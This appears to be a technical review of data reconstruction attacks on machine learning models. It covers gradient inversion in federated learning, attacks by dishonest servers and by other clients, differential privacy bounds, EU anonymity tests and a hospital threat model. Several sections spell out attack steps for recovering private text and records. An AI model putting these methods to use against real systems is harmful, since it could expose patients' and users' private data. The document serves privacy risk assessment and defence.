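*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025, revised 2026) tests how well gradient matching works under more realistic conditions. The server in the tests follows the protocol and has the labels, but no image generator or other learned prior.

They first strengthened the attack. Many clients send back their stored normalisation averages along with the update. With the usual settings, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's average, so the server can compute

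batch average = 10 × new average − 9 × old average

For example, if a stored average rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch average was 5. The attacker then favours pictures that produce the same averages inside the network.

The researchers ran this attack on two versions of ResNet18, using batches of 16 small photographs. The original version applies normalisation and a simple activation function after each convolution, and the other applies them before. The two networks are the same size. The attack recovered recognisable content from the network that normalises first and nothing meaningful from the original. When clients trained in inference mode, the original became vulnerable too.

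The images recovered from the two networks look different, but their similarity scores are close. On a scale where 1 means identical, the attack scored 0.054 on the vulnerable network and 0.041 on the resistant one. A weaker version of the attack, which estimated the averages from other data, scored 0.040 on the vulnerable network, and the researchers still counted it as a success. They therefore judged the attacks largely by looking at the images.

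### Object detectors and ImageNet classifiers

Valadi and colleagues also ran what they believe is the first test of gradient inversion on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a photograph. They attacked YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR with one image per update. In training mode, all the reconstructions were noise or faint colour. In inference mode, the attack recovered faint but visible structure from YOLOv8-nano and failed on the other two.

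The researchers also devised a test to help tell whether the gradient lacked the information or the search failed to find it. They moved in small steps from random noise to the client's real image. At each step, they checked whether moving towards the image lowered the attack's objective more than any of ten random moves of the same size. For the detectors in training mode, a random move did better at 88% to 97% of steps, so an attacker starting from noise would have no reliable direction to follow. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, no random move did better.

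Passing the test doesn't guarantee a successful attack. On small photographs, random moves beat the right direction only 1% of the time for ConvNeXt-T and 9% for ViT-B/16, a pure vision transformer, but the attack failed on both. The researchers suggest that many different pictures produce nearly the same gradient in these networks.

They then attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet, at the normal resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

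| Network | Images in the update | What the attack recovered | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours | 0.387 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | Weak overall colour | 0.343 |
| SwinV2-T | 1 | Weak overall colour | 0.338 |
| MaxViT-T | 1 | Almost only noise | 0.214 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | Almost only noise | 0.017 |
| Swin-T | 2 | Almost only noise | 0.108 |

Only Swin-T leaked any recognisable structure, and adding a second image removed it. SwinV2-T leaked none in this test, but images could be fully reconstructed from it once its first layers were adapted to 32-pixel images. A test on small images can therefore badly overstate the risk to the same kind of network on full-size images.

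### Would a better prior change the result?

These failures are good evidence against plain gradient matching, but the researchers tested only one image in each setting. They chose the ImageNet image from five candidates because it leaked most from Swin-T, so another image might have leaked more from another network. They also warn that medical systems often use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable. They tested only images, whereas the hospital project that ended after a Swedish regulator raised concerns about such attacks used tables of records.

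Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company that benefits if customers consider these attacks impractical. Their code is public, so others can check the results.

The biggest gap in these tests is the lack of a learned prior. GradViT, a 2022 attack that Valadi and colleagues describe, uses one to reconstruct 224-pixel images from the gradients of vision transformers. Its prior favours images that produce typical internal statistics in a convolutional network trained on other images. GradViT found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks, whereas the most resistant model in the table above was a transformer, ViT-B/16. Valadi and colleagues argue that a server may not have such prior knowledge of its clients' data. That is plausible for rare medical scans, but anyone can download a network trained on everyday photographs.

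Valadi and colleagues also tried to measure how much a prior could add. They started the attack from the real image mixed with noise, a better starting point than any real attacker would have. For ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the reconstruction was no better than the starting image. But a learned prior guides the search at every step, not just at the start, so this experiment doesn't rule out attacks like GradViT.

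Priors also make reconstructions less accurate. Guo and colleagues find that attacks which search a ready-made generator produce sharp images with similar content, but do not recover the original inputs.

### Why text is easier to recover

A vocabulary is finite, so an attacker can test every token instead of searching through continuous pixel values. DAGER, a 2024 attack, does this with the gradient of an attention layer. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, give the relation it uses:

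∂*L*/∂*W* = *Z*ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*Q*

Here *L* is the training loss, *W* holds the layer's weights, *Q* is the layer's output, and each row of *Z* is the embedding of one token in the client's text. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of those embeddings. If the text has fewer tokens than an embedding has dimensions, these sums all lie in only part of the embedding space. The attacker checks which tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings in that part, which keeps the tokens in the client's text and rules out nearly all others. In a model that reads from left to right, the attacker can then extend each sentence one token at a time.

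The check stops working when the batch is too large. In three dimensions, two arrows define a plane, and a third arrow chosen at random almost certainly points out of it and fails the check. But combinations of three arrows usually cover the whole space, so every arrow passes. For a model whose embeddings have 768 numbers, the limit is about 48 texts of 16 tokens each.

DAGER also fails when noise is added, because the embeddings no longer fit exactly. TIGER instead searches for the embeddings closest to the right part of the space. With the kind of noise used for differential privacy, at levels up to 0.001, TIGER still recovered over 70% of words by one measure of overlap, while DAGER recovered almost nothing. TIGER may fail with more noise.

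### An attack by another client

The attacker doesn't have to run the server. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) present an attack by an ordinary client, who sees only the weights before and after each round. The difference between them, divided by the learning rate, is the average gradient *G*. The attacker knows their own gradient *g*ₐ, so the average for the other clients is

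*R* = (*cG* − *g*ₐ) / (*c* − 1)

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker lists the tokens that the other clients used, which leave non-zero rows in the gradient of the model's input layer.
2. The attacker assembles candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient and by how likely the model finds each sentence.
3. The attacker computes the gradient each candidate would produce and keeps the candidate only if that gradient appears in *R* at a consistent strength.
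4. The attacker subtracts the confirmed sentences' gradients from *R*, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and repeats the process.

The researchers tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using an update averaged over 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and further passes recovered 49 more. None of the accepted sentences was wrong. The update covered 2,048 tokens, well above the 768 at which DAGER's check fails.

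Shrikanth and colleagues report that earlier attacks recovered no sentences exactly, even from small batches. This result overstates the improvement over those attacks because one of them, DAGER, can't recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, so a sentence that is otherwise perfect counts as a failure.

The attack recovers less as the amount of text grows. With 512 sentences averaged together, it recovered a little over 40%, and with much larger averages, almost none. On emails, recovery was complete at up to 48 tokens but dropped sharply at 96, where a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. The full attack also needs a particular transformer design, used by both Pythia and GPT-J. On GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were correct.

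### Fine-tuning updates and mixed data

Clients often fine-tune a large model by training a small set of added weights, for example with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This makes updates much smaller, but they can still leak training data. *MineGrad* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect recovery of short texts from individual users' LoRA updates. Guo and colleagues recovered low-resolution images from fine-tuning updates but failed with high-resolution ones.

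Gradient inversion also works on some models that combine images and text. *Gradient Inversion of Multimodal Models* (Ben Hemo, Zolfi and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed private document content from the gradients of models that answer questions about documents. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) mainly concerns LoRA updates from vision transformers, but it also tests an attack on SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The attack beat an older method on batches of four small photographs. The test assumed that the server already knew the captions, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could recover a private image and its caption together.

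### What a server that alters the model can do

A dishonest server can choose weights that make the clients' gradients easier to separate. Diana and colleagues use this against tables of records, which are otherwise difficult targets. Errors are harder to spot in a reconstructed table than in a reconstructed photograph, because a false row of ages and incomes looks as plausible as a real one. Existing exact attacks by an honest server also require the batch to have fewer records than each record has values, which limits them to small batches for most tables because they have few columns.

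In their attack, the server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different threshold, so all of them compute the same score for a given record. Suppose one neuron responds to scores above 40 and its neighbour to scores above 50. The server sets the later layers so that subtracting one neuron's adjusted gradient from the other's cancels the records that activate both, leaving only those that scored between 40 and 50. If there is just one such record, the division described earlier recovers it exactly.

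To check that the interval contains only one record, the server divides it further in the next round and randomly changes the weights of the last layer. This alters how strongly each record contributes to the gradient. The gradient of a single record changes only in length, while the combined gradient of several records also changes direction.

Against a client with 2,048 US census records, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and confirmed them all by round 12. An older attack needed 20 rounds, even when given information about how close together the records were. After four rounds, the older attack had about 1,000 correct records and 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart. Both attacks were tested on a small fully connected network, with a client that used its whole dataset in every round and did not check the weights it received.

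Other dishonest servers target particular images. One method trains the model together with a secret decoder that extracts images from the updates. Another lets the attacker describe the target images in words, then alters the model so that matching images dominate the gradient.

### Can clients notice?

Clients agree on the network's design in advance, so they can easily spot added layers. Altered weights are harder to see, but Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that clients can sometimes detect them. In their scheme, each client keeps its model from the last round it took part in and compares it with the new one. The client looks for improbably regular weights, a jump in the loss on its own data, or a collapse in the size of its gradients.

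These checks caught every altered model in tests of four attacks. The false alarm rate was below 1% in 19 of 22 set-ups but reached 34% and 24% in two with only ten clients. Less sensitive settings cut those two rates to about 4% and still caught nearly all the attacks. Over 200 rounds, however, a 4% rate would give each client about eight false alarms, and clients may start to ignore the warnings.

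Carletti and colleagues ran each attack with its published settings, but a server that knew about the checks could try to keep the loss and the gradients within normal limits. The attack by Diana and colleagues came later, but a client could look for its identical first-layer weights.

### Batches, local steps and hidden updates

Larger batches protect photographs well against plain gradient matching, as results on Swin-T show, but protect short texts less. Taking several local steps also hinders attacks on images, because the client computes every gradient after the first at weights the server never sees. Shrikanth and colleagues found that local steps made no difference to their text attack across 20 combinations of step count and learning rate. But when the learning rate is small, several steps produce nearly the same update as one larger step, so clients that train for longer may be safer.

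Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This hides the single-image updates that most image attacks depend on. It doesn't stop the attack by another client, which needs only the average. Some dishonest servers can also get around it. In one attack, the server sends each client different filters so that their contributions remain separable in the sum, though the layers it adds to the model are easy to spot.

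When Shrikanth and colleagues added noise to the updates, their attack recovered no sentences at any noise level they tried. Unlike TIGER's developers, they had not adapted their attack to noise. Noise also makes the trained model worse. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, derive a bound on how much worse the model gets for simple, bowl-shaped losses, and this bound quadruples when the noise doubles.

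### When clients hold different data

Some clients are easier targets than others. A small clinic may compute its update from a handful of records, while a large hospital averages over hundreds. Unless secure aggregation hides who sent each update, the server also knows which clinic a reconstructed record came from. A client whose records nearly all have the same label is harder to attack by gradient matching, because Guo and colleagues find that repeated labels make the images' gradients more alike.

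Unusual data could also make an honest model look suspicious to a client. Carletti and colleagues gave their clients different mixes of labels and still caught every attack. The checks also worked well when only 30% of clients took part in each round, although a client's saved model could then be many rounds old.

### Which data are at risk, and from whom?

| Data | Server follows the protocol | Server alters the model |
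|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Recovery is unlikely from modern networks in training mode with several images per update, but strong learned priors remain a concern | Recovery is feasible if clients don't check the model |
| Text | Recovery is feasible for short texts in small or moderate batches, including by another client | The risk is at least as high, because the server can also use the honest attacks |
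| Tables of records | Recovery is usually partial and hard to verify | Exact recovery is feasible from small fully connected networks |

Hospitals that train an image classifier together should therefore worry most about a dishonest or hacked server, and checking the model each round addresses that risk. Companies that fine-tune a language model together can't rely on such checks, because the attack by another client doesn't change the model.

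## How strong an attacker should a deployed system be judged against?

Some researchers plan for an attacker who knows almost everything, because a defence that stops this attacker also stops every weaker one. Others plan for attackers who could plausibly exist, because full protection against an attacker who knows almost everything can ruin a model's accuracy. Regulators face a similar choice when they decide whether a model counts as anonymous under EU data protection law.

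### An attacker who knows all but one record

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study an informed adversary who has the model's weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and who tries to reconstruct the missing record. They accept that such an attacker is unrealistic, but use it because a defence that works against it also works against more realistic attackers, and because the definition of differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker.

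For simple models such as logistic regression, the informed adversary can calculate the missing record exactly. For a neural network, the attacker adds a substitute record to the known data, trains a new model, and repeats this with thousands of other substitutes. The attacker then trains a separate network, the reconstructor, to predict the substitute record from the weights of each resulting model. Given the weights of the real model, the reconstructor outputs a guess at the real missing record. It produced close copies of handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

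Hiding the weights gave little protection. Reconstructions were only slightly less accurate when the attacker saw only the model's raw scores for a few hundred images. But the attack on digits failed when the attacker didn't know the model's random initial weights. If the developer had fine-tuned a public model, an attacker would know most of the initial weights.

The experiments show that a classifier's weights can hold enough information to identify a single record. But the attacker needed all the other records to isolate the effect of the missing one, so the experiments don't show that an outsider could extract that information.

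### From differential privacy to a limit on reconstruction

A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. In pure differential privacy, δ is 0. DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every training step.

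To connect this definition to reconstruction, Balle and colleagues define reconstruction robustness. Suppose the missing record comes from a prior distribution that represents what the attacker already believes about it. Training is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack can get within an error of η of the record with a probability greater than γ. Let κ be the probability that the attacker's best guess would come that close without the model. Pure differential privacy then guarantees that

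γ ≤ κ · e^ε

To see why, note that if we replace the missing record with a fixed one and retrain the model, the new model contains no information about the missing record, so an attack on it succeeds with probability at most κ. Switching back to the real record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε.

If the attacker's prior chance is one in a million and ε is 8, then e^ε is about 2,981 and the attack succeeds at most 0.3% of the time. If ε is 14, e^ε is about 1.2 million, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees no protection. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

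| What the attacker has to guess | Chance without the model | ε at which the bound reaches 1% | ε at which it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's VKORC1 gene variant, from how common each variant is | 36% | Above 1% at any ε | 1.0 |
| One scan among 10,000 equally likely ones | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| One record among a million equally likely ones | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| A 28 by 28 greyscale picture, to within half the largest possible length, knowing only that length | At most 1 in 10²³⁶ | 539 | 543 |

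The last row shows why a very large ε can still be useful. An attacker with almost no prior knowledge has to guess 784 values, and the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of values. An attacker who knows what such pictures usually look like has a much better chance. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate κ for an attacker with a good image generator.

Balle and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to be too cautious when estimating κ, because the bound already assumes the attacker knows every other record. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) derives a bound that uses the prior chance of the attacker's specific guess, so it can be stricter for an unusual guess than for a typical one.

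### What the guarantee leaves out

A differential privacy guarantee usually covers one record, but a person may contribute many. With pure differential privacy, *k* records from the same person multiply ε by *k*, so a face classifier trained on 64 photographs of each person at an ε of 1 per photograph protects each person only at an ε of 64. This matters for class representatives because each class in a face classifier is one person. To protect people, the developer has to limit the combined effect of each person's photographs.

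The bound also doesn't limit what a model reveals about a population. The informed adversary already knows the other records, so anything they imply about the missing one counts towards κ. This is why attackers in Jayaraman and Evans's hospital experiments could still infer ethnicity from a network trained with an ε of 1.

The standard calculation for DP-SGD also assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate update, which makes the bound stricter than some systems need. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Balle and Mahloujifar, 2023) distinguishes this attacker, who might run the server in federated learning, from one who sees only the final model, such as someone who downloads it. Researchers have yet to derive an equally tight guarantee against the second attacker for neural networks.

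### Planning for attackers who could exist

A developer who wants a strict guarantee may have to accept a much worse model. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attaxonomy* that the all-but-one attacker is often far too strong to help developers choose ε. They study an attacker who knows only the distribution the records came from, and prove that differential privacy limits this attacker too.

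*Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) compares three attackers on medical images. The worst-case attacker has the target image in a set of candidates and only has to work out which candidate was in the training data. The relaxed attacker doesn't have the target image, but has a tool that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened. The realistic attacker runs a federated learning server and can change the network and the training settings, but has no images. According to an earlier version of the study, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), this attacker may know the images' dimensions but nothing about their contents.

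The table shows results for about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. The classifier predicts whether a lesion needs immediate treatment, and on its score, 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect predictions. The first two risk columns are theoretical upper limits, and the last risk column is the share of images that an actual attack reconstructed.

| ε | Classifier's score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Realistic attack |
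|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No differential privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At an ε of one billion, the formal guarantee is worthless, yet the attack recovered nothing and the classifier performed as well as one trained without noise. On a set of 131 liver scans, a model trained with a strict ε of 1 could barely outline tumours. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, since even a tiny amount of noise stops a known attack with almost no loss of performance.

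Their realistic attacker is stronger than most real attackers in some respects. The server processes one image at a time and inserts layers that let it recover the image from the gradient by division. A client who inspected the model would notice these layers. With a batch of 3,328 images, the size used for ordinary training on a larger dataset, the same attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without differential privacy.

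The 0% figures don't rule out partial leaks, though. An image counted as reconstructed only if its similarity score was above 80%, so a blurrier picture that still revealed something about a patient counted as a failure. The study also excludes membership inference, on the grounds that someone who already has a patient's image has little reason to attack the model, but learning that the image was in the training data can itself reveal a diagnosis.

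### Does a better prior defeat the noise?

The biggest weakness of the realistic attacker is the lack of any knowledge about images. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, analyse the same kind of attacker mathematically. The server chooses a model whose gradient is the private image itself, so the attacker receives a scaled copy of the image with noise added. The expected squared error is then at least

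C²σ²

where C is the limit on the gradient's length and σ is the noise multiplier. If the attacker obtains *T* noisy copies of the same image, averaging them divides this figure by *T*.

This formula describes the raw output of one attack and doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve. If C and σ are both 1, the formula gives an expected error of at least 1. But an attacker who knows only that pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 can ignore the output and submit a plain mid-grey picture, which has an error of at most 0.25.

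In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024), Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, including Ziller, argue that it is overly optimistic to assume an attacker has no prior where image priors are common. They used a diffusion model to clean up the noisy copy. How well this worked depended on the ratio C/σ, where a higher ratio means less protection. When the ratio fell to about 20, the results began to differ from the originals but still shared features such as gender and overall colour. At 5 or less, they were unrelated to the originals.

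The attacker can also work out which features to trust without seeing the original. A diffusion model gives a slightly different picture each time it runs, and features that stay the same across several runs probably come from the private image. The average similarity between runs was a good guide to how close the reconstructions were to the original.

These results cast doubt on the safety of an ε of one billion. For the skin images, that setting used a noise multiplier of 0.02, which gives a ratio of 50 if C is 1. A diffusion model trained on skin images might therefore recover much of what the noise hid from the simpler attack. The comparison is rough because the images and settings differ, but it is still a reason to rerun the medical test with a learned prior.

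The quality of the prior matters too. A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs did less well on chest X-rays, although it still produced reasonable reconstructions when there was little noise. Schwethelm and colleagues accept that an attacker with no prior remains realistic where suitable images are hard to find. Public collections of chest X-rays are easy to find, so a hospital that trains on such scans can't assume an attacker has no prior.

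### When the training set is tiny

An attacker with no private records can still succeed when a developer trains on very few images. *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) assumes that the attacker has the published weights and knows the training method, the size of the training set and the kind of data in it, but not the random starting weights of the newly trained layers. As in the informed adversary's attack, a reconstructor learns from example models to turn weights into images, but here the attacker trains those models entirely on other data.

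At a setting where only 1% of reconstructions would match an unrelated training set by chance, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against a face classifier trained on ten photographs and 4.3% of the time against one trained on 40. Adding enough differential privacy to stop the attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

The chance rate matters because this attacker is satisfied with any training record. If a particular guess has a probability κ of resembling one randomly chosen record, its probability of resembling at least one of *N* records is

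1 − (1 − κ)^*N*

With a κ of 0.001 and 5,000 records, the result is 99.3%, even though the attacker has learned nothing from the model. A developer should therefore test large datasets with named targets, or report the chance rate as well.

The finding limits how far developers can rely on a weak guarantee. Noise that barely affects a model trained on a large dataset can badly degrade one trained on a few dozen records, such as a hospital's scans of a rare disease. Publishing a model fine-tuned on so few patients is hard to justify without a strong test.

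### Attacks improve, but published weights can't be recalled

Testing a system against today's attacks can't show that it will withstand future ones. Some face classifiers and defences that resisted early attacks failed against later ones. Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks could come closer to their theoretical limits.

If a company keeps its model behind an interface, it can respond to a new attack by returning less detail, retraining the model or shutting it down. None of this helps once other people have copies of the weights. A patient's diagnosis can remain sensitive for life, so a published medical model may need to be judged against attack methods developed ten or twenty years after its release.

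Differential privacy offers a partial answer, because no later calculation on the published weights can increase the factor e^ε. But κ, the attacker's prior chance of success, can rise if another hospital leaks a collection that includes the same patient's scans, and the limit on the chance of successful reconstruction rises with it. The developer should allow for this when choosing ε.

The case for planning for the worst is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a service. Even for published weights, an ε of 1 isn't always justified, because a tumour detector that misses tumours also harms patients. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* treats the choice of ε as a matter of policy, which technical estimates of risk and accuracy can inform but not settle.

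### The test in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained how those authorities should judge whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. This depends on whether someone could obtain personal data from the model with "means reasonably likely to be used", a test taken from the GDPR.

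The EDPB lists factors that correspond closely to the entries of a threat model:

- the training data, including how unusual the records are, as well as the model and the training procedure
- how the developer releases the model, and who can use it
- what other information an attacker might have
- how much time and money it would take to get that information
- the technology available now, and how it is developing

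This attacker is weaker than the informed adversary, because few people could obtain all the other training records. But regulators also have to consider unintended users, so a developer can't assume everyone with access is honest. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining a person's data, whether directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant "for any data subject", meaning anyone in the training data. A low average success rate is therefore not enough if a few people with unusual records are badly exposed. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so it gives no value for γ.

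Tests alone can't answer the question either. The EDPB includes model inversion among the attacks to test against, but says that resisting well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Developers should also document their threat models and risk assessments. If a regulator can't confirm from the evidence that the developer's safeguards work, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

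A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but the developer has to comply with data protection law when using or sharing it, for example by having a legal basis. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion guides regulators as they judge individual cases, but it predates many of the attacks and defences described above.

### A Swedish hospital project

An uncertain risk assessment can keep a project from continuing, as in a Swedish pilot that Valadi and colleagues describe. Two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which patients would return to hospital after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information. It said that gradient inversion would be difficult but could allow one participant to reconstruct another's private data. The providers did not extend the project.

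The regulator had reason to consider the other participant as an attacker. With only two participants, each can work out the other's update exactly from the average of the two updates, even with secure aggregation. However, an honest participant could usually recover only part of a table of records from that update.

The two hospitals could have measured the risk by training the same model on invented patient records and having one hospital try to reconstruct the other's records. A successful attack would have revealed a specific problem to fix, though a failed one wouldn't have proved the system safe. Valadi and colleagues say that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the privacy risks properly. They also point out that exaggerated fear and false reassurance both do harm.

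### One hospital model, released in two ways

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 20,000 chest X-rays to detect 14 findings, and no patient contributes more than three scans. It could let other clinics send X-rays to the model through an interface, or it could publish the weights. The table shows how the threat model differs between these two options.

| Entry | Behind an interface | Published weights |
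|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rebuild a patient's scan, or find out whether someone was a patient | The same |
| Whose data | Every patient, especially those with rare findings | The same |
| Access | Scores for the 14 findings, through a clinic's account | Weights, training code and the public model the hospital started from |
| Prior knowledge | Public X-rays, and perhaps an older scan of the target | The same, plus data that may leak later |
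| Resources | 1,000 queries a day per account | Unlimited queries, and years of better attacks |
| Success test | The reconstruction matches the target better than one from a model trained without that patient | The same |
| Main test | A query-only attack within the limits, and an attack with the weights in case someone steals them | An adaptive attack with the weights and a strong X-ray generator, plus a formal limit |

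Both versions need an evaluation method that can distinguish between patients, not just diseases. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data* describes a network that predicts whether two X-rays come from the same person. The hospital could use such a network to compare each reconstruction with the target's real scans. The hospital should also repeat the attack on a model retrained without a sample of patients.

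A simpler check would be whether the reconstructions reveal a patient's age or sex. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, a classifier given images reconstructed from chest X-ray models trained with an ε of 10 identified the patient's sex no better than chance, and its age estimates were off by about 19 years on average. These results cover only the attack in the study, so they can't replace an adaptive test.

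To test the interface, the hospital should give its testers an ordinary clinic account with the real query limit. One account can send 365,000 queries in a year, enough for several published score-based attacks on faces, so the limit alone may not prevent an attack. The hospital should also test whether monitoring queries and rounding scores hinder the attack. If the model withstands the query-only attack but not the one that uses the weights, the hospital should guard the weights as carefully as the patient records.

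Before publishing the weights, the hospital should also measure membership risk for each patient, as Knolle and colleagues did. It can then use the formal bound to choose ε. If it thinks an attacker might narrow a patient's scan down to 10,000 equally likely candidates, and wants to keep the chance of success below 1%, pure differential privacy requires

ε ≤ ln(0.01 × 10,000) ≈ 4.6

This limit applies to all of a patient's scans together, so with up to three scans per patient, ε can be at most about 1.5 per scan. On the skin image dataset, which is half this size, the classifier trained with an ε of 1 was only slightly better than guessing. If the chest X-ray model is equally poor, the hospital could collect more data or keep a more accurate version behind the interface, where it can still withdraw the model if a better attack appears.
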